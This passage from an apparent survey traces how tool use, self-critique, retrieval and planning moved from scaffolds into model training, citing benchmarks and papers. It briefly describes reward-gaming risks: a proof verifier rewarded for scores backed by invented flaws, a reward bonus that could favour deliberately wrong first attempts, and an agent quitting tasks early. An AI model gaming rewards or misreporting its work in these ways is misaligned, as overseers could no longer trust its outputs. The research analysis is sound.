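The fine-tuned model had an interpreter and examples of its use but did about as well as the text-only model, so these alone do not explain the final score. Reinforcement learning then added 26 points. By the end, the model used code on nearly 98% of questions, started using it earlier in its answers, and wrote responses about 40% shorter. But Feng and colleagues do not report how the final model performs with the interpreter switched off. The 27-point lead over text-only training is a difference between two differently trained models, so it does not measure the interpreter's scaffold gain.

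The model also learned to recover from some errors. In one case, its code failed because it had not defined a function called "greedy". After receiving the error message, it added the definition and reran the code. Feng and colleagues say their training data contained no explicit examples of such corrections, though Qwen2.5 had probably seen many examples of debugging in its earlier training.

Feng and colleagues excluded the interpreter's output from the loss, so the model learned to write code and use the results without learning to predict them and thereby replace the interpreter. R1-Zero, a much larger model, scored higher on the same competition without an interpreter, so the benefit they found for a 32-billion-parameter model may not carry over to larger ones.

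In April 2025, OpenAI brought similar training to a major commercial model, o3. The company said it had used reinforcement learning to teach o3 how and when to use tools during its reasoning. In ChatGPT, these tools included web search and a Python interpreter, both running on OpenAI's servers.

Training now often covers many tool-using tasks at once. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of agents trained in several stages, collected datasets that used different tool-call formats, converted them all to Qwen3's JSON format, and removed examples with malformed calls. It argues that with mixed formats a model has to learn several ways of writing the same operation, which makes it harder to transfer skills between tasks, and that a single format makes it easier to build a reliable harness.

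### What the model absorbed

Models trained in these ways have taken over most of the control policy, but the resources are still outside them:

| Part of tool use | Early wrappers | Models trained to use tools |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the call | Examples in the prompt, with code to catch mistakes | Mostly absorbed for familiar formats |
| Decision to call a tool | A router, a fixed rule or examples | Largely absorbed |
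| Choice of arguments | A trained router or examples | Largely absorbed |
| Reading the result | Examples showed how to use it | Largely absorbed |
| Recovery from errors | A rule for trying again | Partly absorbed, if the wrapper returns the error |
| Interpreter, or the service behind an API | Outside | Outside |
| Permission to run the call | Outside | Outside |

The wrapper still has to tell the model which tools are available, recognise each call and return its result. Anthropic reports that letting Claude Opus 4.6 filter these results with its own code raised its score on BrowseComp, a test of web browsing, from 45.3% to 61.6%.

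### Performance with unfamiliar tools

Training on examples of tool use can make a model favour the tools it already knows. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) found that a model trained only on records of correct tool use called familiar tools unnecessarily. Models that also learned to try out tools before relying on them improved most on problems that required unfamiliar tools.

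Other training methods transfer well to new tools. *AutoTool* (2025) trained a model to choose from a large collection of tools, then restricted it to 886 that it had not seen in training. Its performance on AIME 2024 and HotpotQA was less than 2% lower than when it had access to all 1,346 tools. But a new tool can still have a familiar kind of interface, and changes to the interface can reduce performance more. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) reports that agents often overfit to the API formats in their training data.

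In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by rewriting one set of tools in 31 ways. For example, a tool for changing an order might become one option in a larger tool. Software translated every call back into the original action, so the tasks and possible outcomes stayed the same. Across eleven models and 2,748 tasks, success rates ranged from 0% to 97% depending on the schema.

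Some of the rewritten schemas require several dependent calls where the original requires one, so the extra calls could explain part of the drop. But success also dropped sharply when each action still took a single call. Combining all the functions in a subject area into one tool lowered success by a median of 19 points across nine open models. Qwen3.5 models lost less than 7 points when the combined tool had a simple list of arguments, but their success fell to between 20% and 25% when the arguments were nested. The two closed models were more consistent, but their scores still varied by 32 points across thirteen schemas.

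Liu and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to see whether it could overcome the problem. Training on the original schema alone left most of the differences. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of schemas reduced them without lowering the score on the original, whereas supervised fine-tuning made the model worse on some other schemas. The improvement carried over to new combinations of the changes in the training data, but not to new kinds of change. A model may therefore have absorbed tool calling in one format and still need a scaffold in another, so Liu and colleagues recommend testing agents on several equivalent schemas.

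## How did self-critique move from an outer loop into training?

In 2023, researchers built scaffolds that asked a model to criticise its work and try again, and some reported large gains. Unlike a model whose code fails in an interpreter, a model rereading its own answer has no error message to guide it. Self-critique is almost entirely control policy, so it looked easy to train into a model. In practice it was difficult, largely because a useful critic also has to leave correct answers unchanged.

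### Draft, critique, revise, stop

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used a single model as writer, critic and editor:

1. Prompt the model for a draft.
2. Return the draft to the same model and ask for specific feedback.
3. Stop if the feedback calls for no more changes, or after four rounds.
4. Otherwise, have the model revise the draft, with all earlier drafts and feedback in the prompt, and go back to step 2.

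In one example, the model wrote a loop to add the numbers from 1 to n. In its feedback, it described the loop as slow and suggested the formula n(n + 1)/2, which it used in the next version.

The gains were large on tasks where quality was a matter of preference or a draft could easily leave something out. GPT-4's preference score for dialogue responses rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, while its mathematics score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attribute the small gain in mathematics to the model's failure to notice errors. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the math solutions. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain in mathematics exceeded 5 points.

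*Reflexion*, by Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), adds self-critique between whole attempts at a task. An evaluator scores each attempt, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and the scaffold puts that reflection in the prompt for the next attempt. In one household game, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug but failed to use the lamp, which it had already seen. It noted the lamp's location in its reflection and succeeded on the next attempt.

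The two scaffolds gave their critics very different information:

| Scaffold and task | Information available to the critic |
|---|---|
| Self-Refine, main experiments | The model's own opinion of the draft |
| Reflexion, HotpotQA | Whether the answer matched the correct one |
| Reflexion, ALFWorld | The game's responses, with either a rule that flagged repetition and slow progress or the model's own judgement |
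| Reflexion, programming | Results from running up to six tests that the model wrote itself |

For programming, Reflexion relied on tests. On 50 hard problems in Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt and 68% with the full Reflexion loop. When Shinn and colleagues removed the tests but kept the reflections, the score fell to 52%. They concluded that the agent could not determine whether its program was correct, so it kept making harmful edits.

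The quality of the model's own tests mattered too. Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, but lowered it from 80% to 77% on MBPP, another such set. Only 1.4% of the programs that passed the model's tests were wrong on HumanEval, compared with 16.3% on MBPP.

### Why the gains disappeared

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the loop has no access to the correct answers. They first reproduced earlier experiments in which the scaffold checked each answer against the correct one and stopped when the two matched. They then removed that check, so the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with up to two rounds of revision.

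| Model and test | First answer | Revision stops at the correct answer | Model decides, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

A little algebra explains the reversal. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, f the fraction of wrong answers that revision fixes, and b the fraction of right answers that it breaks. Revision changes accuracy by

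(1 − a)f − ab

If the loop stops whenever the answer is right, b is zero and revision can't lower the score. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so two random guesses that avoid earlier choices would fix half of the wrong answers on average. That would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that looked like self-correction.

When the model has to decide which answers to change, the fraction of right answers it makes wrong (b) matters, and it matters more for a model that is usually right. GPT-4 scores 95.5% on GSM8K, so the fraction of wrong answers it corrects has to be over 21 times b to break even.

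Huang and colleagues also found that a weak first prompt can make revision look better than it is. Madaan and colleagues had reported that Self-Refine raised scores from 44% to 67% on a task of writing sentences that include a long list of required concepts. When Huang and colleagues put clearer instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before any revision, and Self-Refine lowered the score to 75.1%.

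In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) compared GPT-4 as a critic with programs that check answers reliably. They used 100 problems of each of four kinds. The Game of 24 requires combining four numbers to make 24, and graph colouring requires colouring points so that no two connected points share a colour. Blocksworld requires a plan for stacking blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld disguises the same kind of problem with unfamiliar names. The critic loops ran for up to 15 rounds. In the last column, GPT-4 received no critique and got the same prompt up to 15 times until the program accepted an answer.

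| Problem | One answer | GPT-4 as critic | Program reports only right or wrong | Same prompt repeated, program checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings, so the self-critique loop discarded good answers and often ended with worse ones. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected only about 15% of correct plans, and self-critique helped.

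The last two columns suggest that most of the benefit came from repeated guesses and a reliable check. Stechly and colleagues say that more detailed feedback made little difference, but Blocksworld is an exception in their results. GPT-4's score there rose from 60% to 87% when the program named the first mistake in each plan, although GPT-4 could not reliably produce that kind of critique itself.

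### Training the second attempt

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes SCoRe, a method meant to train this judgement into Google's Gemini models. The model attempts a problem, then gets a prompt saying there might be an error and asking it to correct any it finds. The prompt is the same whether or not the first answer is right. In one example, the model was asked for the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first answered 1, then worked through the product again and correctly answered 3.

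Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of the test problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, on its first attempt but only 41.4% on its second. Kumar and colleagues first tried fine-tuning the model on examples of its own revisions.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Fine-tuning on successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
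| The same, plus right answers left right | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

The successful corrections all began with a wrong answer, so they gave the model no practice at recognising a right one. Adding examples in which the first and second answers were both right stopped most of the damage, but also made the model less likely to change any answer.

Another problem is that training changes the model's mistakes. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a model on pairs of wrong and right answers and found that it got better at correcting the original model's errors but worse at correcting its own new ones. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model practises on its current mistakes. But in ordinary reinforcement learning, a model can earn as much reward during training by giving its best possible answer first and then repeating it as by learning to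 correct errors. Kumar and colleagues found that their models drifted towards repeating the first answer.

SCoRe uses two stages to prevent this. In stage one, the model earns a reward for a correct second attempt, while a penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. It therefore has to improve the second answer without simply moving the improvement into the first. In stage two, both attempts earn a reward, r₁ and r₂, each 1 if correct and 0 if not. The second attempt also gets a bonus of

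α(r₂ − r₁)

where α is a positive number, ideally above 1. With α set to 2 for illustration, the totals are:

| First attempt | Second attempt | Total without bonus | Total with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

With the bonus, changing a correct answer to a wrong one now earns a lower reward than getting both attempts wrong. Correcting a wrong answer also earns more than getting both attempts right. This could in principle reward deliberately wrong first attempts, but first-attempt accuracy rose to 60.0%.

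After this training, the second attempt raised accuracy on MATH by 4.4 points. The original model's second attempt had lowered it by 11.2 points, and Kumar and colleagues' headline figure of 15.6 points is the total change. Of that, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. On HumanEval, where a separately trained Gemini 1.0 Pro had no access to the tests, the second attempt added 12.2 points, compared with 3.0 before training.

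SCoRe also did well when the total number of generated answers was held equal. Majority voting over 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16 solutions and revising each one once raised it by 10.5. The model had learned when to change an answer, but the scaffold still had to prompt it for the second attempt.

### Re-checking within a single answer

Reasoning models can revise their work without a second prompt, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did when it re-checked earlier steps. Their text is full of words such as "Wait" and "However" that often introduce a correction. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) counted these words in training sets. The median example had 30 of them in one large collection of reasoning traces and 170 in another. In five ordinary fine-tuning sets, the median was zero.

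Tsui then tested whether models miss errors because they lack the knowledge to fix them. In one condition, the user's message contains a mistake, such as the claim that 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the same mistake appears at the start of the model's own answer, and the model continues from there. The benchmark measures the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

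A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 20% of the same errors in its own answer has a blind spot of 75%, because its recovery rate falls by three quarters. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without built-in reasoning, while reasoning models had little or none.

Training on corrections accounts for much of this difference. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, very few of them about mathematics, reduced its blind spot on altered GSM8K solutions from 97% to 35%. Adding "Wait" after the error also worked well, without any training. With extended reasoning off, Qwen3-32B recovered on average from 4.5% of the errors in its own answers, and from 79.3% when Tsui added "Wait". With extended reasoning on, it recovered from 89.4%. The weights already contained most of the ability, and a one-word scaffold was enough to bring it out.

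These figures probably overstate how well models correct themselves in ordinary use. Every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so a model that always revises its answers loses no points for changing correct ones. The inserted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. When Tsui presented mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected as the user's, the models fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

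### Training a model to grade its own proofs

A flawed argument can reach a true conclusion, so a correct final answer is weak evidence of a proof's quality. DeepSeek therefore trained a model to judge the argument itself (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*). Before that training, the proof generator often labeled its own proofs correct when a separate verifier could easily find flaws in them.

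The verifier learned from proofs that mathematicians had scored 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, and 0 for fatally flawed. Its reward depended on how close its score was to the expert's, so it could be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right score even if the flaws it reported didn't exist. Shao and colleagues closed this loophole with a meta-verifier, another model trained to judge whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score.

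They then trained the generator to write a proof, list its flaws and score it. If the response has the right format, its reward is

R = 0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score, and m rates how well the generator's analysis supports that score. The generator earns 0 if it gives a fatally flawed proof a perfect score, and 0.24 if it instead reports the flaws and explains them well. It earns 1 for a complete proof with an accurate self-assessment, so its best strategy is to find and repair flaws before finishing.

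The proof generator and the verifier improved in turn. As the proofs got better, their errors became subtler, and the verifier was then trained on them. Each generator started from the latest verifier's weights. In the last two rounds, repeated checks by the models replaced all human scoring. The final generator both wrote and checked proofs.

With a great deal of computation, DeepSeekMath-V2 fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. Mathematicians graded the proofs. A scaffold kept a pool of candidate proofs, with 64 analyses of each, and had the model refine the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64. Training improved the critic, and the scaffold then used it far more heavily than Self-Refine had used an untrained one.

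A separate experiment showed that the generator's own scores could pick out its better proofs, but the same verifier supplied the training signal for those scores and graded the results. The competition results are stronger evidence because the graders were independent.

### Where unaided self-correction stands in 2026

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) repeated the basic experiment with newer models and no outside feedback. The results depended heavily on whether the model could check its answer. In SAT problems, the model must set each variable to true or false so that a logical formula comes out true. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the formula. The other tests here are the open-ended questions from BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's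 Last Exam, which requires expert knowledge. Each pair of figures gives the percentage correct before and after revision.

| Model | SAT | BBEH, open-ended | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini Pro (version 3, or 2.5 for the last test) | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

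This is a clear change from the losses that Huang and colleagues found, although Stav and colleagues compared revision only with a single answer, not with other uses of the same computation. On SAT, revision changed answers from right to wrong in at most 2.1% of problems. It was much less selective on Humanity's Last Exam, where Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of the answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 made slightly more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. In Codenames, a word game with no single right clue, the same model replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

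Gemini 3 Pro's small gain from revision on the open-ended BBEH questions is the best sign of absorption in these results. Its first answers were far better than the weaker models' revised ones, and its score could still have risen by 19 points. Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models may already correct themselves while reasoning. But the requested revision fixed fewer than a tenth of Gemini's remaining errors, so the small gain also reflects mistakes that the model could not find or repair. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that beyond some point, longer self-correction was associated with lower accuracy, including in small reasoning models.

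Reasoning models have therefore absorbed much of the work of finding and fixing mistakes they can check, such as a wrong calculation or an unmet condition. They judge their answers less reliably when they have only their own opinion to go on, because the gap in knowledge that led to a wrong answer can also make it look right on review. DeepSeek's proof training shows that this judgement can improve, but it relied on expert scores at the start. Developers still have reason to keep an independent check in the scaffold, as Anthropic has done with a separate evaluator agent.

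## How did retrieval move from a fixed pipeline into training?

A model that lacks a fact usually can't recover it by rereading its own answer. Retrieval finds relevant text in an outside collection and adds it to the context. In early systems, software searched once for every question, whether or not the model needed help. Later models learned when to search and what to search for, but the text they search is still stored outside the weights.

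### The fixed pipeline

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name, which people usually shorten to RAG. Their system answered questions from Wikipedia roughly like this:

1. Split every article into passages of 100 words, about 21 million in all.
2. Use a neural network to turn each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts about similar things, and store the vectors in an index.
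3. Turn the question into a vector with a second network.
4. Fetch the few passages whose vectors best match the question's vector.
5. Give the question and the passages to a language model, which writes the answer.

The match score for a passage and a question is the inner product of their vectors, found by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results. Lewis and colleagues ran the language model on each passage separately and combined the resulting probabilities, giving closer matches more weight. Most later systems instead paste all the passages into one prompt.

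With retrieval, a language model with 400 million parameters correctly answered 44.5% of Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. T5, with 11 billion parameters, correctly answered 34.5% from its weights alone.

Even this pipeline was partly trained. Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder together with the language model and left the passage vectors fixed. When they froze the question encoder too, accuracy on their development questions fell from 44.0% to 41.2%.

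A few months earlier, Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, had gone further and trained the retriever during pre-training. They hid words in ordinary sentences, such as "the ___ at the top of the pyramid", and had the model retrieve documents to help fill the gap. Each training step changes the relevance score of document z in proportion to

r(z) = [p(y | z, x) / p(y | x) − 1] p(z | x)

where x is the sentence with the gap, y is the missing text and p(z | x) is the probability of retrieving z. Suppose the retriever gives two documents a probability of 0.5 each, and the right word has a probability of 0.8 with one and 0.2 with the other. The overall probability of the right word is 0.5, so r is +0.3 for the helpful document and −0.3 for the other. Guu and colleagues also included an empty document among the candidates, which could take the credit when the gap needed no outside knowledge.

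Retrieval was therefore partly trained from the start. The control policy, which decides whether to search, what query to send and when to stop, moved into training later.

### Learning to control the search

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to use a text-based web browser. The model could search Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase on a page or save a quotation as a reference. GPT-3 had not been trained on the format of these commands, so it learned them from about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. People also compared pairs of the models' answers, and the researchers used about 16,000 of these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores an answer by predicting how much people would like it.

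The best version produced by this method still relied heavily on a scaffold. It generated 64 answers to each question, and the reward model picked one. Judges preferred the chosen answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the same model's answers without this selection 68% of the time, so a good part of the quality came from a selection step outside the model.

Retrieving passages for every question can make some answers worse. In *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023), adding retrieved passages raised ChatGPT's score from 29.3% to 50.8% on questions about obscure subjects, but lowered it from 74.3% to 65.7% on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions. *Self-RAG* therefore trained Llama 2 to generate a marker indicating whether retrieval would help, along with markers rating whether a passage was relevant, whether it supported the model's sentence and how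 useful the response was.

GPT-4 supplied between 4,000 and 20,000 example judgements for each kind of marker. A smaller critic model learned from these and added markers to 150,000 training examples. The final model then learned to generate the markers without the critic. On the obscure questions, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 54.9%. The same base model scored 48.7% when trained on the same examples without markers or passages and given retrieved passages at test time.

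This moved only part of the control policy into the model. Software compared the probability of the retrieval marker with a threshold. The researchers set this threshold low to encourage searching, and at zero for a task that required citations. The software also searched with the original input and the preceding sentence, rather than with a query written by the model.

### Search-R1

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng et al., 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write its own search queries. Suppose a user asks where the director of a certain film was born. The fixed pipeline searches once, using the whole question, and if it retrieves a passage about the film, that passage probably won't give the director's birthplace. A model that controls the search can look up the film, find the director's name and then search for the director.

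The prompt instructs the model to reason, to search whenever it lacks knowledge, and to answer when it has enough. When the model finishes a query, the software pauses generation, fetches three Wikipedia passages and inserts them into the context. The model then reasons about them and searches again or answers, up to a fixed number of actions. If it does neither, the software inserts a sentence telling it to rethink.

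The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The model receives no extra reward for searching or writing good queries, yet it learned to search more often as training went on.

In this kind of training, rewarding a response that contains retrieved Wikipedia text would also train the model to write that text, even though the model did not generate it. Jin and colleagues therefore excluded the retrieved tokens from the loss. Their average accuracy was 43.1% with this exclusion and 34.3% without it. Feng and colleagues later excluded the output of a code interpreter in the same way.

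The table gives the percentage of exact matches for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. PopQA questions are about single facts, while HotpotQA questions require combining several. The last column gives the average score across seven sets of questions.

| Method | PopQA | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no search | 14.0 | 18.3 | 18.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, no search | 20.2 | 24.2 | 27.6 |
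| Fixed pipeline | 39.2 | 29.9 | 30.4 |
| Search loop from a prompt (IRCoT) | 30.1 | 13.3 | 23.9 |
| Search-R1 | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.1 |

This model performed worse than the fixed pipeline when prompted to control its own search. After training, it outperformed the pipeline by 12.7 points, which Jin and colleagues report as a relative improvement of 41%.

Only part of that gain comes from better searching. The pipeline's model had no training on these tasks, and reinforcement learning added 9.5 points even without a search engine. This may be partly because it taught the model to give the short answers that exact matching requires. The best Search-R1 result also started from the base version of Qwen, while the pipeline used the version trained to follow instructions. When Search-R1 started from that version too, it averaged 38.5%, still 8 points ahead of the pipeline. The largest differences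 were on questions that need several facts, where control over the search should matter most.

*ReSearch* (2025), from the same month, also trained search by reinforcement learning without examples of the reasoning steps.

### Agents trained to browse

OpenAI had already released a commercial research agent in February 2025. According to OpenAI's *deep research* system card, the model learned to search, click, scroll and interpret files through reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. Another model graded its responses, using known answers for some tasks and a list of criteria for a good report for others. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, the deep research team predicted that reinforcement learning would be critical to building the most powerful agents. OpenAI then combined this agent with Operator, which worked through a visual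 browser. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* describes the resulting ChatGPT agent, which has a virtual computer with text and visual browsers and a terminal.

These tasks are much longer than Search-R1's. *OpenResearcher* (2026) puts a typical Search-R1 run at two to five turns and says a shortage of long, realistic browsing records is a main obstacle to training open research agents. *SFR-DeepResearch* (2025) generated its own training questions to address a shortage of hard tasks, and describes them as harder than those in existing open sets such as HotpotQA.

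### Searching files without a vector index

Coding assistants now search code in two different ways. Some, including Cursor and Antigravity, build a vector index of the code in advance, according to *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026). In the other design, an agent explores the files directly with ordinary commands. Anthropic built Claude Code on a command line and a text editor, so the model can use grep, a decades-old program that finds exact strings or patterns in files. Searching with grep requires no index, but the model has to guess words that appear in the text.

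Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, compared grep with vector search on 116 questions about long chat histories. They tested ten combinations of model and harness, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and their own harness, Chronos. The search results either went directly into the context or into a file that the model had to open. These are four of the ten combinations, with the percentage of correct answers:

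| Model and harness | Vector, in context | Grep, in context | Vector, in file | Grep, in file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Chronos | 83.6 | 93.1 | 81.9 | 80.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 75.0 | 76.7 | 79.3 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 75.9 | 93.1 | 67.2 | 55.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 75.0 | 81.9 | 82.8 | 81.0 |

When search results were in the context, grep beat vector search in all ten combinations, though its lead in Claude Code with Opus was two questions. When the results were in a file, vector search won in five.

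Grep's general lead over vector search is less secure than its ten wins suggest. In a second experiment, which used the same questions with the full chat histories, vector search led in five of the nine combinations with complete results. Opus in Claude Code scored 94.0% with grep in that experiment and 76.7% in the first. Chronos also gives the model 15 vector-search results before it starts, so its grep scores partly depend on vector search. Sen and colleagues add that chat questions often depend on an exact date or phrase, which favours grep. The safer conclusion is that a model can often search well without a vector index, and that the harness affects the result about as much as the search method.

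Evidence from code also supports this. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) found that vector search has only a small lead over a keyword method that searches whole files. The lead comes from queries that contain no rare name from the code, such as a function name. A language model can add likely names to these queries, and grep-style search then does as well as vector search. The model's knowledge of how programmers name things replaces some of the vector index's work.

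The index can still be useful. Combining the two methods beat either one alone in that study, and an index is more efficient when people search the same code often. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) tested one coding agent with and without a different kind of index, which also records which functions call which. It concludes that the index does more than duplicate good text search, but its firmest claim is only that the index did not make the agent worse.

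### Putting everything in the context

A long context window can make retrieval unnecessary when a collection is short enough to fit in the prompt. A bad search then can't leave out the answer. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, Lewis and colleagues' system answered only 11.8% of questions from Natural Questions correctly. Full context also suits questions about a whole document, such as how often a contract mentions a deadline, which a few passages can't answer.

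Even a context window of a million tokens would hold less than a thousandth of the 21 million Wikipedia passages, which contain about 2.1 billion words. The user also pays for every token the model reads. Repeated questions about one document cost less with Anthropic, which charges a tenth of the usual price for text it has cached from an earlier request.

Irrelevant text can also reduce accuracy. Anthropic advises developers not to load rarely used instructions in advance because each added token uses up some of the model's attention. In the file experiment by Sen and colleagues, grep results worked at least as well in the context as in a file in every combination, but vector results worked better in a file in half of them. Opening a file adds a step that can fail, so leaving text outside the window helps only if the model reliably reads it.

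Putting the whole collection in the model's context is therefore a reasonable replacement for retrieval when the collection is small and stable. If it is large or changing, the model still needs some way to select what to read, and training has improved its ability to do that.

### Facts that stay outside

When a model controls a search engine, the engine's contents stay outside the model's weights. Lewis and colleagues showed this by asking their system about 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With a 2016 copy of Wikipedia, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with a 2018 copy, 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the copy and the year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% or lower. Replacing the copy updated the answers without any training. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that knowledge in weights is expensive to update and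 hard to trace to its source.

Models have trouble recalling rare facts, even ones older than their training data, and better reasoning helps little. Jin and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 on PopQA closed-book, meaning that it had to answer from its weights alone. It answered 14.0% of questions correctly, and reinforcement learning without search raised this only to 20.2%. With the fixed pipeline it reached 39.2%, and Search-R1 reached 45.7%.

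Those scores come from a small model, and larger ones recall more. In the closed-book tests by Asai and colleagues, ChatGPT answered 29.3% of the obscure questions correctly, compared with 14.7% for the smallest Llama 2. A larger model may therefore need fewer searches for facts that were in its training data, but it can't recall the name of a leader who took office after its training ended.

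## How far have planning, context management and delegation moved into models?

A model that spends hours searching, writing code and testing it fills its context window with its own history. For jobs this long, developers built scaffolds that planned the work, decided what to keep in the context, and delegated parts of the job to separate model calls. Newer models have made some of this software unnecessary. Several teams have also trained models to summarise their own history or to delegate, though these models still need a scaffold to act on their output.

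### Anthropic's harness for building software

Rajasekaran (2026), in *Harness design for long-running application development*, describes how he built such a harness at Anthropic and then removed parts of it as new models came out. The harness turned a request of one to four sentences into a working application. It used three agents, each a Claude model with its own instructions:

- The planner expanded the request into a full product specification. It left out fine technical detail, because a mistake there would carry over into the code.
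- The generator wrote the application in "sprints", each covering one feature.
- The evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would and graded each sprint on several criteria. If any grade was below its threshold, the sprint failed and the generator got a list of faults to fix.

Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator exchanged files until they agreed on what to build and how to test it. For a level editor, they agreed on 27 criteria.

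Rajasekaran first compared this harness with a single agent, using Claude Opus 4.5 for both. He asked each to build a program for making retro video games. The harness cost over 20 times as much, and its planner specified 16 features, far more than the single agent attempted. The single agent's game didn't respond to controls. The harness's game was playable, although one level had a wall too high to jump.

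He then tried to simplify the harness. When he cut many parts at once, the results got worse and he couldn't tell which parts mattered, so he began removing them one at a time. The table includes an earlier change, the removal of context resets.

| Part of the harness | Problem it addressed | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Sonnet 4.5 ended work early as its context filled up | Dropped with Opus 4.5 |
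| Sprints | Opus 4.5 needed the work divided up to stay coherent | Dropped with Opus 4.6 |
| Evaluator | The generator missed bugs and left features unfinished | Kept, but used after the build instead of after each sprint |
| Planner | The generator started without a specification and built too little | Kept |

A context reset clears the window and starts a new agent, which reads a handoff file about the state of the work. Compaction replaces earlier parts of the session with a summary, and the same agent continues. Anthropic had found that compaction alone did not stop Sonnet 4.5 from finishing early, a behavior the company calls "context anxiety". This behavior was largely absent in Opus 4.5, so Rajasekaran dropped the resets and relied on automatic compaction, a simpler way for the harness to manage the context.

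With Opus 4.6, he removed the sprints and asked for a browser-based music production program. The generator worked coherently for over two hours without sprints. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator still found serious gaps, such as a record button that captured no sound and audio clips that users could not move.

The evaluator's value depended on how close a task was to the limit of what the generator could do reliably alone. The game maker was near that limit for Opus 4.5, and the evaluator found problems throughout the build. Opus 4.6 could do more unaided, so the evaluator added cost for little benefit on easier tasks, but it still helped with the hardest parts. Suppose an evaluator checks 100 features. The check costs about the same whether the generator got 70 right, leaving 30 faults to find, or 99 right, leaving one.

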